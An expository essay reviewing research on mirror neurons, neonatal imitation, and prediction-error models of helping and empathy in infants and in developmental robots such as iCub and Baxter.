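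Infants' hands may play the part of the duckling's calls. Two- to three-month-olds spend most of their waking time looking at their hands, and newborns move their hands more when they can see them. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest that even the timing of infants' movements helps. In one experiment on frogs' visual cells, the lasting gain from repeating a stimulus after t minutes was roughly

gain = 20t − 2t²

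for intervals of up to ten minutes. The gain peaks at 50 when t is 5, and falls to 32 when t is 2. Infants have a burst of movement about every two minutes, which seems too often. But they don't make the same movement in every burst. If a particular grasp occurs in 40% of bursts, it comes round every five minutes on average, which is the best interval for the frog cells. Nobody had measured the real percentage, however, and a suitable choice of it would make any rate faster than one burst every five minutes look ideal. The evidence that infants look at their hands is much stronger than the evidence about timing.

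The theories make different predictions:

| Theory | Newborns | An action the infant has never seen and done together | Reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active intermodal mapping | They copy some gestures | The infant can copy it once able to make the movement | Difficult, if evolution protects the code |
| Associative sequence learning | They do not copy | The infant cannot copy it without links for its parts | Easy |
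| Canalised Hebbian learning | They may or may not copy | The infant has no learned match for it | Possible, because the links are Hebbian |

### Do newborns imitate?

In 1977, Meltzoff and Moore reported that infants in their first weeks copied adults' facial and hand gestures. Meltzoff later reported imitation in babies as young as 42 minutes old. These results contradicted Piaget, who thought infants could not copy facial expressions until about the end of their first year. Many psychologists took the results as proof that the match between seen and performed actions is inborn.

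A baby who sticks out her tongue at a woman doing the same may just be excited by the woman rather than imitating her. Researchers therefore check whether babies stick out their tongues more after seeing someone else do it than after seeing, say, an open mouth. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 infants with nine gestures at four ages between one and nine weeks. The infants were as likely to respond with a different gesture as with the matching one.

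Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, which lists 11 design flaws that they believe biased the experiment against finding imitation. They also reanalysed the raw data and concluded that the infants had imitated one gesture, sticking out the tongue. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls this reanalysis "statistically liberal". It also found that infants who seemed to imitate more as newborns did not differ in their later social behaviour.

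*Does neonatal imitation exist?* (Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, 2021) combined 336 results from 26 papers, covering 949 newborns according to Davis's public dataset. On average, infants made a gesture more often after seeing it, by 0.68 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score after seeing the gesture would be higher than about three-quarters of scores in the comparison condition. The effect is sizeable, but results varied greatly between experiments.

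Researchers on both sides had blamed such variation on differences in method, and their advice was sometimes contradictory. Meltzoff and Moore recommended that infants not meet the experimenter beforehand, while others recommended giving infants time to get used to the situation. Davis and colleagues tested thirteen features of method and found that none explained the variation, but the researchers' institution did. According to Heyes, a few laboratories were more likely than the rest to find large effects, and positive results were more likely to be published.

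Davis and colleagues allow that some laboratories may do something important that nobody has recorded, or that newborns may not imitate and the average may come from flexible choices in how researchers collect and analyse data. Either way, the case for a general inborn code is weak. Even Meltzoff and colleagues, in their reanalysis, defend only tongue protrusion, but a code for comparing seen and felt movements should also work for other gestures that newborns can make. Tongue protrusion in response to a model also fades after the second month and is almost gone by the fifth, so it may have little to do with imitation in older infants.

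Reports of imitation in newborn monkeys have a similar weakness. Some experimenters compared a monkey's response to a person sticking out their tongue with its response to a rotating disk, so the monkey might just have reacted more to a face. Heyes reports that a stricter comparison between gestures found no imitation.

Even if newborns don't imitate, they may not have to learn the match. An inborn code could mature after birth, as teeth do, though without newborn imitation Meltzoff and Moore would lose their best evidence for it.

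### Can training reverse the match?

When people watch someone move an index finger, the muscles of their own index finger normally become slightly active. In 2007, Caroline Catmur, Vincent Walsh and Heyes trained adults to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move. After training, seeing an index finger move activated the muscles of the little finger more than those of the index finger. Brain areas with mirror properties usually respond more to the sight of hand movements than foot movements. In a 2008 experiment, training people to move their hands while watching feet, and their feet while watching hands, reversed this pattern.

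A theory of inborn mirror neurons could accept that experience has some influence, but Heyes argues that this result shows more than that. In her view, evolution usually protects important adaptations from disruption, so a short course of odd finger movements should not be able to reverse one. The ease of the reversal suggests that the links are ordinary learned ones. But it doesn't show how people acquired the original match, because training can also change inborn responses; a nurse, for instance, may learn to lean towards a smell that once made him recoil.

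Piano lessons provide more direct evidence that people can learn at least some links between perception and action. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults who had never played showed no activity in the premotor cortex when they heard piano music, but did after five one-hour lessons. Evolution cannot have supplied a link between a piano note and the movement that plays it, so the adults must have learned it. They had heard each note as they played it, just as an infant sees its own hand as it moves it.

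Reversal training doesn't help to choose between Heyes's theory and that of Del Giudice and colleagues. In both theories, infants' experience builds the links, and different experience can rebuild them. The theories differ on whether infants evolved to get that experience.

The associative theory also has to explain why matching links usually become stronger than non-matching ones. People often respond to an action with a different one. When a mother lets go of a spoon, her child takes hold of it, and this should link the sight of letting go with the command to grasp. Heyes accepts that everyday life produces such "counter-mirror" links. The theory therefore holds only if matching experience is more common or more reliable for most actions, which researchers could check by recording what infants see and do. Oberman, Hubbard and Mccleery (2014) argue in *Associative learning alone is insufficient*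 that such learning is only part of the explanation.

### Does grasping help infants follow other people's grasps?

In *Developmental correspondence between action prediction and motor ability in early infancy* (2011), Kanakogi and Itakura compared infants' own grasping with their ability to predict someone else's. They tested twelve adults and four groups of twelve infants, aged 4, 6, 8 and 10 months. In one video, a hand came up from the bottom of the screen and grasped one of two toys. In others, the back of the hand rested on the toy, or a mechanical claw grasped it. An eye tracker recorded whether each person looked at the toy before the hand or claw arrived.

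Eleven of the twelve four-month-olds could not yet grasp a ball, and the group looked at the toy only after the hand had reached it. In each older group, eleven of the twelve infants could grasp with one hand, and on average they looked at the toy before the grasping hand arrived. They did not reliably look ahead for the back of the hand or the claw, while adults anticipated all three.

The infants' skill at grasping was also correlated with how early they looked (0.41 after allowing for age), accounting for about 17% of the variation in looking. The correlation for the back of the hand was 0.29 and was not statistically significant. But with only 31 infants, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance, so the link may not be specific to grasping.

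Training experiments give better evidence about cause. Three-month-olds rarely manage to pick anything up, so Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave some of them mittens that stuck to toys. The infants then repeatedly watched an adult reach for one of two toys before the toys switched places. Infants who had already used the mittens looked longer when the adult reached for the other toy than when the adult reached for the same toy in its new place. They seemed to expect the adult to want the same toy again. Infants without this practice looked equally long at both kinds of reach. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016) add in *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* that watching someone else use the mittens did not have the same effect.

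Experience of acting therefore seems to help infants follow similar actions by others, but it isn't always necessary. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe experiments in which infants treated non-human agents, and even physically impossible body movements, as having goals. They also discuss a proposal that infants first work out the goal from other cues, and the motor system then helps predict how the action will unfold. On that view, an infant could look ahead to the toy without first matching the hand's movement to one of its own.

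None of this rules out an inborn code, because an infant who cannot grasp has no grasping command for the code to match to the sight of a grasp. A stronger test would let two groups of infants practise grasping, one of them with a bib hiding their hands. If the match comes from seeing and doing together, the infants who cannot see their hands should gain less from the practice, whereas if the code is inborn, feeling the grasp should be enough.

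### How do people match faces?

The theories differ most over actions that people cannot see themselves perform, which Heyes calls "perceptually opaque". A child can learn to make an "okay" sign by trying out finger positions and comparing each with what she saw. She cannot check a facial expression this way without a mirror, and a bow looks very different to the person bowing than it does to an observer.

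Active intermodal mapping is most useful for facial expressions. If an infant can compare the sight of a smile with the feeling of one, it can match them without a mirror or a parent's help. On the associative theory, infants learn the match from mirrors and from people who respond with the same expression. Del Giudice and colleagues also give parents a role, but suggest that evolution made adults prone to imitate and exaggerate babies' expressions, and made babies attentive to responses that follow their own movements.

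This explanation predicts that infants will sometimes learn the wrong match. Suppose a mother nearly always answers her baby's smile with a smile, but answers crying with a pained look half the time and an angry look the other half. Del Giudice and colleagues expect the child to link seeing smiles with smiling, but to link both pained and angry faces with its own distress. They also predict weaker motor responses to faces in sighted infants of blind parents, because these infants see their expressions imitated less often. If the match came from an inborn code, it should not depend on the parents in this way.

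Carina de Klerk and colleagues (2019), whom Heyes cites in support of the associative theory, measured small muscle responses in four-month-olds as they watched other people's actions. Infants whose mothers imitated their facial expressions more also mimicked faces more. Mothers' imitation was unrelated to infants' mimicry of hand actions, but there was preliminary evidence that infants who looked more at their own hands mimicked hand actions more.

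This pattern fits both learning theories, because infants need other people to show them what their faces are doing but can watch their own hands. If mothers who imitated more had babies who were more imitative in general, those babies should have mimicked hand movements more too. Still, a baby with a very responsive face may encourage its mother to imitate faces in particular. Researchers could test this by asking randomly chosen parents to imitate their infants' expressions more often for several weeks.

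### What do recordings from neurons add?

Recent research has improved the description of mirror neurons but hasn't settled where they come from. In 2026, Bougou and colleagues found shared codes for acting and watching in people, and Dolan described such codes in macaques. But these brains already had years of experience seeing and performing actions, so either an inborn match or a learned one could have produced the codes.

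The macaque results do make the simplest description of learning less plausible. In Heyes's 2010 account, some motor neurons become mirror neurons when they become linked to visual neurons that represent the same action. If single cells rarely respond alike during acting and watching, learning may instead have to connect one pattern of activity across many cells with another. An associative process can do that, but it involves much more than linking one visual cell to one motor cell.

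Researchers studying infants mostly rely on mu, a brain rhythm recorded from the scalp that weakens both when people move and when they watch others move. Robson and Kuhlmeier point out that researchers cannot tell from this rhythm whether the same neurons or neighbouring ones respond in the two cases, and that nobody has concrete evidence of mirror neurons in human infants. The evidence for a map of the body in infants' brains is also thin, and Meltzoff and Marshall (2020) call the development of such maps "understudied". Heyes notes that even a recording of mirror neurons in a newborn would not explain how a cell for opening the mouth came to respond to an open mouth and not to open eyes.

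### Does blurred perception bridge the theories?

Nagai argues that the arm-waving robot reconciles Meltzoff and Moore's account with Heyes's. The robot learns to link seen and performed actions after "birth", as Heyes proposes, but it uses the likeness between self and other that Meltzoff and Moore emphasise. It needs neither an inborn way to compare sight with feeling nor a partner who imitates it.

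The two likenesses differ, however, because Meltzoff and Moore's infant compares the sight of someone else's movement with the feel of its own, while the robot compares the sight of someone else's arm with the sight of its own arm. The robot's comparison is much easier, and it leaves out faces, for which Meltzoff and Moore most need their code.

The robot is closer to Heyes's account, because it learns by watching itself, which Heyes already counts as a source of experience. Animals also commonly extend what they learn to similar things, as when a pigeon trained to peck at a green light pecks at a slightly bluer one. A child could extend a link from her own waving hand to her brother's in the same way, without confusing the two.

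In a study of self-observation, Chaminade and colleagues connected a robotic hand with 16 degrees of freedom to a simple visual system through an associative network. This was enough for basic imitation, and the results suggested that such a network could also extend to new actions.

Nagai's proposal does help explain something that Del Giudice and colleagues take for granted. In their account, an infant links a command to visual neurons that respond to its own grasp, and those neurons then respond to other people's grasps as well. Otherwise, the learned link would not help the infant understand anyone else. The same neurons could respond to both because the infant's perception is blurred. Alternatively, the visual system may see a grasp sharply but recognise it from its shape and movement, whatever the hand's size or position.

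### What would show that infants need the blur?

Plain association from being imitated, association that spreads to similar sights, and Nagai's account can all produce a match for waving. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could teach infants an unfamiliar hand movement that they can see themselves make, and ensure that nobody imitates it. The infants would see another person make the movement, but at times unrelated to when they make it themselves. Researchers would then measure whether seeing that person make the movement activates the muscles the infants use to make it.

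If infants have to see and do the action together with other people to acquire the match, they should show no match. If learning spreads to similar sights, infants who see the likeness should show a match whether they learn the movement early or late. Nagai's account predicts that infants will match the movement if they learn it while they still group their own actions with other people's, but will match it less well or not at all if they learn it after separating the two. Younger infants should therefore outperform older ones, which would be unusual because older infants are usually better at learning movements.

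Researchers would need to check how each infant groups movements, because age alone is a poor guide, and vary how much the other person's action looks like the infant's. Under Nagai's account, an infant should find a match more easily when someone beside it moves a hand that appears similar in size and position to its own than when someone across the room does. Ordinary spreading also depends on likeness, so researchers would need to find the advantage for younger infants to distinguish Nagai's account from it.

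The published evidence for Nagai's account still comes mainly from robots. In 2011, 河合 (Kawai) and colleagues acknowledged that biologists and neuroscientists had not yet confirmed that immature vision helps mirror neurons develop. In 2019, Nagai supported the bridging claim with the robot experiment and cited no test of it in infants.

The mitten experiment comes close to the right design, because it gave infants a new action and then measured how they perceived someone else performing it. But the adult wore the same kind of mitten as the infants, and the researchers did not compare infants who had coarser perception with those who had finer perception. The grasping videos that Kanakogi and Itakura used also favoured a match, because the hand entered from the bottom of the screen, roughly where infants see their own hands. Both results fit the idea that likeness matters, but they do not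 show that infants once mistook another person's hand for their own.

The Osaka group has modelled the mitten experiment without blurred vision. *Motor Experience Alters Action Perception Through Predictive Learning of Sensorimotor Information* (Baraglia, Copete and colleagues, 2015) simulated a humanoid robot that either practised 500 reaches before watching someone else or only watched. A network learned to predict what would happen next from the hand's position, its movement towards or away from the objects and, during practice, the robot's own motor signals. If the robot had practised, its predictions were more accurate when it began to watch the other person.

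The researchers had the other person's hand start from the same place as the robot's and follow a similar path, and they gave the program the hand's position directly from the simulator. Because the two movements were so alike, the robot could use its own experience to predict someone else's reach without a period of poor eyesight. The result supports a role for practice and similarity in learning to follow other people's actions, but the early confusion between self and other in Nagai's account remains untested in infants.

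## Can a robot help someone because it takes their goal for its own?

Robots have helped people by treating a person's goal as their own, most reliably when the result is the same whoever completes the action. *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior* (Baraglia, Nagai and Asada, 2014) proposes that infants help because someone else's unfinished action leaves them with a prediction error. An infant who watches a man reach for a clothespin expects him to pick it up. If he can't reach it, the error grows until the infant picks it up.

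Baraglia (2016) points out in *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior* that goal alignment explains how an infant might come to share another person's goal, but not why the infant would then act on it. The proposal supplies that explanation.

### How a missing step leads to an action

The 2014 program represents an action as a series of steps, such as reaching for a ball, grasping it and putting it in a box. The researchers gave it examples of completed actions, and it counted how often one step followed another. They supplied every step and object as a symbol, so the program never had to recognise a hand or a ball in an image.

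When someone performs a step, the program picks the most likely next step that the objects present allow. It then calculates the prediction error:

PE = β × P × (1 − e^(−O)) × (1 − e^(T − t))

Here P is the probability of the predicted step, and O is the number of times the program has seen that step before. T is how long the current step usually lasts, and t is the time since the program recognised it. β is 0 until t exceeds T and 1 after that. Once PE exceeds 0.6, the program performs the predicted step.

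Suppose a woman has reached for a mug and the program predicts with a probability P of 0.8 that she will grasp it. Reaching usually takes two seconds, and four have passed, so the last factor is 0.86. If the program has seen this grasp four times, PE is 0.68 and the program acts. If it has seen the grasp only once, PE is 0.44 and it does nothing. Waiting longer would make no difference, because PE could never rise above 0.51. The program also never acts when two next steps are equally likely, since P is then at most 0.5.

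Baraglia and colleagues trained the program on up to 14 actions and then showed it actions that failed. After seeing four actions once each, it responded to 9.52% of the failures and never helped. After seeing all 14 actions four times each, it responded to 54.76% and helped in 19.04%, which is consistent with 23 and 8 out of 42 tests. Of the other 15 attempts, 3 followed a wrong prediction. In the remaining 12, the program predicted correctly, but performing the predicted step did not help.

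For example, a man might reach for a ball and fail to get it. The program correctly predicts "grasp the ball" and performs the action itself. That ends its prediction error, but the man still doesn't have the ball. Baraglia, Nagai and Asada note in *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots* that 14-month-olds hand an out-of-reach object to the adult and almost never keep it. Baraglia considers the program's improvement with experience similar to infants' development, but the program has trouble with one of the first kinds of help infants give.

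### The toy car and the marker

For his 2016 thesis, Baraglia changed the program so that it learned from its own actions instead of other people's. He also removed O from the formula and set the threshold at 60% of P. As a result, P cancels out, and the program acts about 0.9 seconds after the usual duration has passed, however uncertain its prediction of the next step is. The 2014 version held back when its prediction was uncertain.

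He tested the new version on iCub, a child-like humanoid robot, with a toy car and a marker on a table. The robot first tried to push and cover each object, and stored only the two actions that had an effect, pushing the car and covering the marker. It then watched people try the same things. In ten trials with five participants, the robot completed the push in 80% of cases and the covering in all of them. It started about five seconds after it recognised the person's reach. When people tried to push the marker or cover the car, it did nothing, because it had not stored those actions.

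These tasks avoid the problem with the ball. Once the robot covers the marker, the marker is covered for everyone, so the robot can help by doing what the person was about to do. The high success rates therefore don't show that the robot could hand someone a ball.

To solve that problem, Baraglia and colleagues had proposed in 2015 that the robot predict states instead of actions. It would treat other people as part of the environment, so "hand touching ball" would be a possible state of the world, just like "block touching block". The robot could then bring about the predicted state by any means available. The paper describes only the results they expected.

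Baraglia later tested state prediction with 18 people, who each arranged objects on a tray with a larger robot. Differences in perspective no longer caused problems, but the researchers had given the robot the finished arrangement in advance, so it did not have to work out the person's goal or adopt it. Fourteen participants liked the robot least when it waited for prediction error to build up before helping, and some called it "lazy" or "hesitant". Thirteen preferred a robot that helped whenever it could.

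### A robot that plans its own way to help

*Affordance-Based Altruistic Robotic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Imre, Oztop and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that infers the result a person is trying to achieve. The robot, a two-armed Baxter, first learned affordances, the actions that an object makes possible. It pushed and grasped 28 objects in 417 arrangements to learn, for instance, which ones roll.

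When a person moves something, the robot compares the path of the hand with the paths that would lead to each object. It also checks what could happen at each object. If a hand carries a ball towards a basket and a cup lying on its side, the robot predicts that the ball will go into the basket, because it would fall off the cup.

The program withholds the predicted result from the part that plans the robot's movements. If the person's hand stops making progress, the program passes the result to that part, and the robot pursues it as its own goal. The robot can do this without copying the person, either by taking the ball and putting it in the basket or, if the hand is too far away, by pushing the basket towards the person.

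The lead researcher tested the robot in 24 random arrangements. The robot inferred the goal correctly in about 96% of them, and the pair completed the task in 71%. Ten people who knew nothing about the system then tried ten tasks each, and 68 of the 100 attempts succeeded. Nineteen failed because the robot handled objects badly, and eight because it and the person had trouble handing objects to each other. Only five failures came from misjudging an object's affordances or which object the person intended to use.

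The tasks differ too much to compare 68% with the 19.04% from 2014. But the reasons for failure suggest that predicting results was an improvement. The 2014 program usually failed because it took the wrong action, while Imre and colleagues' robot usually chose the right action but performed it clumsily.

People's opinions of the help did not always match the result. One woman held out a toy she wanted to put in a distant box, expecting the robot to take it. The robot instead pushed the box towards her so she could drop the toy in herself, and she counted this as a failure. In another task, a participant rated the robot highly for placing an object on a stack, even though the object fell off. The robot's program had no information about whether anyone was satisfied.

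### Does the robot have to confuse itself with the person?

In Nagai's theory, an infant acts on another person's failure because it cannot yet tell that person's actions from its own. The robot experiments rest on this assumption but do not test it. In the 2014 program, the researchers supplied the self-other mapping by using one symbol, such as "grasp", for both a step seen in others and the program's own version of it. The program had learned its sequences entirely by watching others, so it had no earlier actions of its own to confuse with theirs.

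The iCub learned from its own actions, but Baraglia explicitly assumes that it can assimilate other people's actions. The program finds a participant's hand by skin colour and identifies the type of reach from the hand's position relative to the object. The robot also learned and watched in separate phases, so it had little opportunity to mistake a participant's movement for its own.

The arm-waving robot learned a self-other mapping but had no occasion to help, while the iCub helped without having learned one. Two other models from the group come closer to connecting these abilities, though both concern prediction rather than helping. Baraglia and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach, and it used its own experience to predict someone else's reach. *Motor development facilitates the prediction of others’ actions through sensorimotor predictive learning* (Copete, Nagai and Asada,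 2016) is based on the same idea. Imre and colleagues' robot learned affordances from its own actions, but its program labels anything that enters from the side of the scene as a human hand. None of these robots learned the mapping through early confusion and then used it to help.

Helping also doesn't seem to require confusing oneself with the other person. The program needs to interpret other people's actions with knowledge it can use for its own actions, and it needs a rule for acting when they fail. Imre and colleagues' robot has both, but it keeps the goal it infers separate from its own plans until the person gets stuck. The researchers suggest that infants may lack this restraint because their prefrontal cortex, which helps control behaviour, is immature. If so, an infant might adopt a woman's goal too readily without mistaking her hand for its own.

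A robot that confuses itself with others would be worse at handing things over. If it represents the goal only as "ball in hand", it can satisfy the goal by holding the ball itself. It has to represent whose hand the ball should end up in, even if it has no concept of a self.

### Do infants share a feeling or a goal?

The theories of helping that Nagai uses come from a review by the psychologist Markus Paulus, *The Emergence of prosocial behavior* (2014). Paulus concludes that infants' helping, comforting and sharing depend on different mechanisms and have various motives. An infant might therefore comfort a crying friend because it shares her feeling, and pick up a dropped spoon because it has adopted someone's goal as its own.

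The best-known evidence comes from a 2006 study in which Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult fail at ten tasks in front of 18-month-olds, such as trying to put books in a closed cabinet with both hands full. According to *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, infants did the helpful thing more often in six of the tasks than in a comparison condition where the adult showed no interest in the goal. In those six tasks, the infants were therefore responding to more than an object on the floor or a closed door. There was no difference in the other four. In later work, 14-month-olds also helped, mainly by handing over objects that were out of reach.

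Shared feelings and shared goals could both produce this behaviour. Baraglia favours shared goals partly because of how early infants start helping. If emotion sharing requires a self-other distinction that matures after 14 months, it cannot explain the earliest helping. But this argument depends on which kind of self-other distinction emotion sharing requires. A concept of self seems to develop in the second year, whereas infants can tell their own kicking from another infant's by five months. An infant may not need a concept of self to notice that someone else is upset. Baraglia also cites reports that 12-month-olds show concern for people in distress and sometimes comfort them.

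Infants help things that don't look human, which is a further argument for shared goals. In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, Kenward and Gredebäck (2013) showed 60 infants aged 17 months a yellow ball with cloth eyes that bumped repeatedly into a barrier. The barrier was either a row of three blocks, which blocked the ball's way, or only the middle block, which the ball could have gone around. Infants moved the ball past the barrier in 15% of trials with three blocks and 5% of trials with one.

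The ball had no arms or legs, so infants could not have related its movements to their own by matching body parts. They also lifted the ball, which it could not do for itself. A program that only performs the next step it expects from the other agent could not help in this way, but one that predicts states could.

But the experiment doesn't show that infants adopted the ball's goal. Kenward and Gredebäck think infants may have felt empathy for the ball, since people readily see emotions in moving shapes. They also looked for signs that goals spread by something like automatic imitation. In that case, infants should sometimes have knocked the ball into the block themselves, at least when the way was clear and the ball seemed to be trying only to knock into the block. Infants did this in only 6% of trials in either condition. They also helped the ball much less often than infants of about the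 same age help adults, so something specific to people may also matter.

A 2012 experiment by Robert Hepach and colleagues measured arousal, or bodily alertness, which shows in pupil size. According to *A construct divided*, two-year-olds became more aroused when someone could not complete a goal, and calmed down once the person received help, whether from the child or someone else. Kenward and Gredebäck take this as evidence that children care about the person's welfare. The result suggests that children want more than credit for helping, but it doesn't distinguish concern from prediction error, because the error also disappears when a third person completes the action, as it does in Baraglia and colleagues' 2015 design.

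Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by separating the expected result from the person's satisfaction. Suppose a woman reaches for a red cup and can't get it, and someone gives her a blue one that she clearly likes just as much. A child watching this should relax if they care about her, but stay tense if the missing step is what bothers them. In another version, she gets the red cup but is visibly disappointed because it is cracked.

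Children's feelings about their own failures are similarly ambiguous. *Young children show negative emotions after failing to help others* compared children who failed to complete their own tower with children who failed to help someone else complete one. Both groups showed similar emotions. The children who failed to help may have adopted the other person's goal, as goal alignment suggests, or they may just have disliked failing at a task.

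### Do infants help the person who needs it?

If infants help to relieve need, they should favour the person who needs help more. Paulus (2019) tested this in *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* with 48 children aged about one and a half and 51 aged about three and a half. In one task, two women each had a xylophone and reached for the same drumstick, which fell to the floor. One had several spare drumsticks beside her and the other had none. They looked equally eager and disappointed.

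Across six tasks of this kind, the older children helped the woman in need 88 times and the other woman 62 times. The younger children showed no significant preference, helping the woman in need 30 times and the other woman 40 times.

The younger children behaved as a system that reduces prediction error might. Both women reached and failed, so completing either action would remove an error, and the spare drumsticks would make no difference. But we would expect the same result if the children cared about both women and didn't realise that one already had what she needed. The children looked at both women in nearly every trial, but this doesn't show that they understood why the spare drumsticks mattered. Only 20 of the younger children helped, so a modest preference could have gone unnoticed.

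Research with younger infants also suggests that children understand goals before they understand helping. In *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, 12-month-olds recognised what a character was trying to do, but gave no sign of understanding that a helper made the task easier. This fits goal alignment, although infants might be able to help before they can recognise others helping each other.

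Some psychologists think the youngest helpers mainly want to join in. *The Social Origins of Human Prosociality* describes infants as first helping in shared activities during their first year, without intending to benefit others, and developing that intention during their second. Paulus mentions infants who put laundry in a box and soon take it out again. Emotion sharing has trouble explaining this, because it isn't much help to the parent. Goal alignment does too, because an infant who had adopted the goal of getting the laundry into the box should leave it there. An infant who enjoys handling laundry with a parent has reason to put it in and to take it out.

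The robots show that helpful behaviour can arise without concern for the person helped, so helpful behaviour alone is not enough to establish concern in an infant.

### When ending the error does not help

Dahl and Paulus, in *From Interest to Obligation*, call an act prosocial if it tends to promote others' welfare, whatever the motive. The robots sometimes act prosocially by that definition. Other-directed motivation is a stricter requirement because the aim must be the other's welfare. *The emergence of human prosociality* adds that recognising a need is not enough, since people can see that someone needs money and walk past. The robots do have a motive to act, but it is to reduce their own prediction error.

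An agent that aims at a person's welfare usually acts like one that aims to end an error, but their actions differ when the two aims conflict. Nagai gives the example of a person who tries to pull a toy car towards himself. The robot would complete the pull from its own side of the table, moving the car further away from him. In his simulations, Baraglia counted such acts as failures to help, even though they ended the program's error and the program could not distinguish them from successes.

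A robot can also act on a goal that the person has dropped. In one iCub trial, a participant withdrew his hand and began a different action while the error was still rising, but the robot went ahead with the action it had predicted earlier. The program treats a man who reaches for a biscuit and then decides against it much like one who can't reach it, because in both cases the expected grasp doesn't happen. Imre and colleagues' robot could make a similar mistake, since it steps in when a hand stops making progress.

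A better predictor could avoid some of these mistakes by learning what people do when they give up on something. But a robot that predicts accurately can still follow a person's habits instead of her wishes. Suppose a woman has put sugar in her tea on 19 of the past 20 mornings, and today she pours the tea and stops. With P at 0.95, O at 19 and two seconds of unexpected delay, the 2014 formula gives 0.82, so the robot adds the sugar. If she has just decided to give up sugar, the robot has made her morning match its prediction by doing something she didn't want.

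The formula also doesn't distinguish harmful goals from harmless ones. If a small child stretches towards a bottle of bleach that adults often pick up, a robot that takes over goals as Imre and colleagues' robot does might push the bottle closer. Their design includes a module for high-level decisions that could in principle block such an action, but they left it inactive in the experiments because the robot had no goals of its own. To block the right actions, the module would need information about what is dangerous and for whom, which prediction error doesn't provide.

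The robots' only response to a large prediction error is to perform an action. Nagai's broader theory allows other responses. An infant who looks away from a struggling man no longer receives the signals that conflict with its prediction, so unless it remembers that he is still struggling, the error ends without anyone helping him. The theory would need something more to explain why an infant would help when looking away is easier.

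Learning could also reduce the error, and nothing in the theory's equation favours acting over learning. The researchers avoided this problem in 2014 by training the program only on successful actions. Suppose instead that it kept learning while it watched a man with a weakening grip. He has picked up his cup in 8 of 10 attempts, but then he fails five times in a row. The program's estimate of P falls from 0.8 to 8/15, or about 0.53. The error can no longer reach 0.6, so the program stops helping him as his grip gets worse. Someone who cared whether he could drink would have more reason to help after each failure.

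## Does mirroring another's state lead people and animals to care?

The helping robots adopted people's goals but had no feelings to share. Asada and others who want to build empathy into robots think that shared feelings could lead to concern, so they extend the self-other mapping from movements to emotions. Suppose a girl sees her brother grimace in pain. This activates her own command for grimacing and some of the feeling that goes with it. At first this is only emotional contagion, because she doesn't know that the feeling began with him. Once she can distinguish herself from others, she recognises the pain as his, and her distress turns into concern.

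Researchers have observed only some of these steps. Watching an action activates motor areas in monkeys and people, and feelings spread among people and among rodents. But the claim that matching a movement also produces the matching feeling is an assumption. *Motor empathy is a consequence of misattribution of sensory information in observers* describes it as an extrapolation from research on actions, based on the supposition that mirror neurons influence the brain areas involved in emotion.

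The idea that telling self from other turns contagion into concern is also an assumption. A bully can know that the pain he causes is someone else's and still feel no concern. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, concern also requires positive regard for the other person. Someone who has that regard can feel concern without catching the feeling, for example by imagining how a friend must feel after bad news.

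### Does copying a movement bring the feeling with it?

Rats and mice catch fear and pain from one another, but apparently not by copying movements. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* points out that copying should make the two animals' movements match closely in time. A rat that watches another freeze a lot also freezes a lot, but not at the same moments, and it doesn't jump when a shocked rat jumps. The arm-waving robot's mapping may therefore be the wrong basis for this kind of empathy, although people could still catch emotions by copying facial expressions.

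The word "mirror" can hide this gap. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* divides the human mirror system into a sensorimotor part, which mainly serves movement, and an emotional part. Evidence that one part matches self and other does not show that the other part does too, or that the first drives the second.

If motor mirroring produces empathy, people whose brains mirror actions more strongly should be more empathic. Soukayna Bekkali, Peter Enticott and colleagues looked for this pattern in 52 papers with more than 1,000 participants. *There is only weak evidence that mirror neurons underlie human empathy* (Jarrett, 2019) reports that they found no link between mirroring and "motor empathy", the automatic copying of other people's movements. They found weak evidence linking both sharing and understanding feelings to activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a supposed mirror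 area, but no evidence of a link to activity in another, the inferior parietal lobule.

These results may understate the link between mirror neuron activity and empathy, because most of the research measured empathy by questionnaire and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure mirror neuron activity in people. There were also signs that positive results were more likely to be published, which may have made the link look stronger than it is. None of the research showed that mirror neurons cause empathy. More recently, *Empathic Dimensions Influence Motor Resonance Magnitude* reported a relationship when people watched actions directed at objects, but not when they watched other actions.

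Stronger mirroring in the brain may not even lead to more copying. Bial Foundation's *Could seeing themselves in a mirror help babies copy others?* (2026) describes an experiment with four-month-olds. Those who had spent time looking at their own reflection showed a larger increase in sensorimotor brain activity when they watched other people's facial expressions, but they did not copy the expressions any more than before.

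### Why might a shared feeling help nobody?

Shared distress, like a prediction error, can end without anyone helping. A man on a train who grows tense when a baby screams could relieve his tension by picking up the toy the baby has dropped, which would also help the baby. He could also relieve it without helping the baby, by moving to another carriage or by putting on headphones and breathing slowly.

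Psychologists call this kind of self-focused upset personal distress and distinguish it from empathic concern, which is directed at the other person. Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Caring babies*, explain that people can feel concern only if they keep their own arousal under control, and that they become anxious about themselves when it rises too far. If so, catching more of someone's distress could make a person less likely to help.

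*Why help others?* describes two-year-olds who saw that their mother had hurt her leg and stroked their own leg instead of comforting her. They may have been soothing themselves or unsure whose leg was hurt. In another experiment, preschoolers heard a baby crying. Some showed signs of distress, such as downturned mouths, but on the whole the children showed concern and tried to help. Distress did not directly predict helping, although distressed children seemed more likely to ask why the baby was crying.

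The psychologist Daniel Batson designed a way to separate the two motives. A volunteer watches someone suffer and can help at some cost. The experimenter lets some volunteers leave early and makes others stay and watch. The two motives then predict different behaviour:

| Volunteer's main feeling | Leaving is hard | Leaving is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal distress | Helps | Leaves |
| Concern | Helps | Helps |

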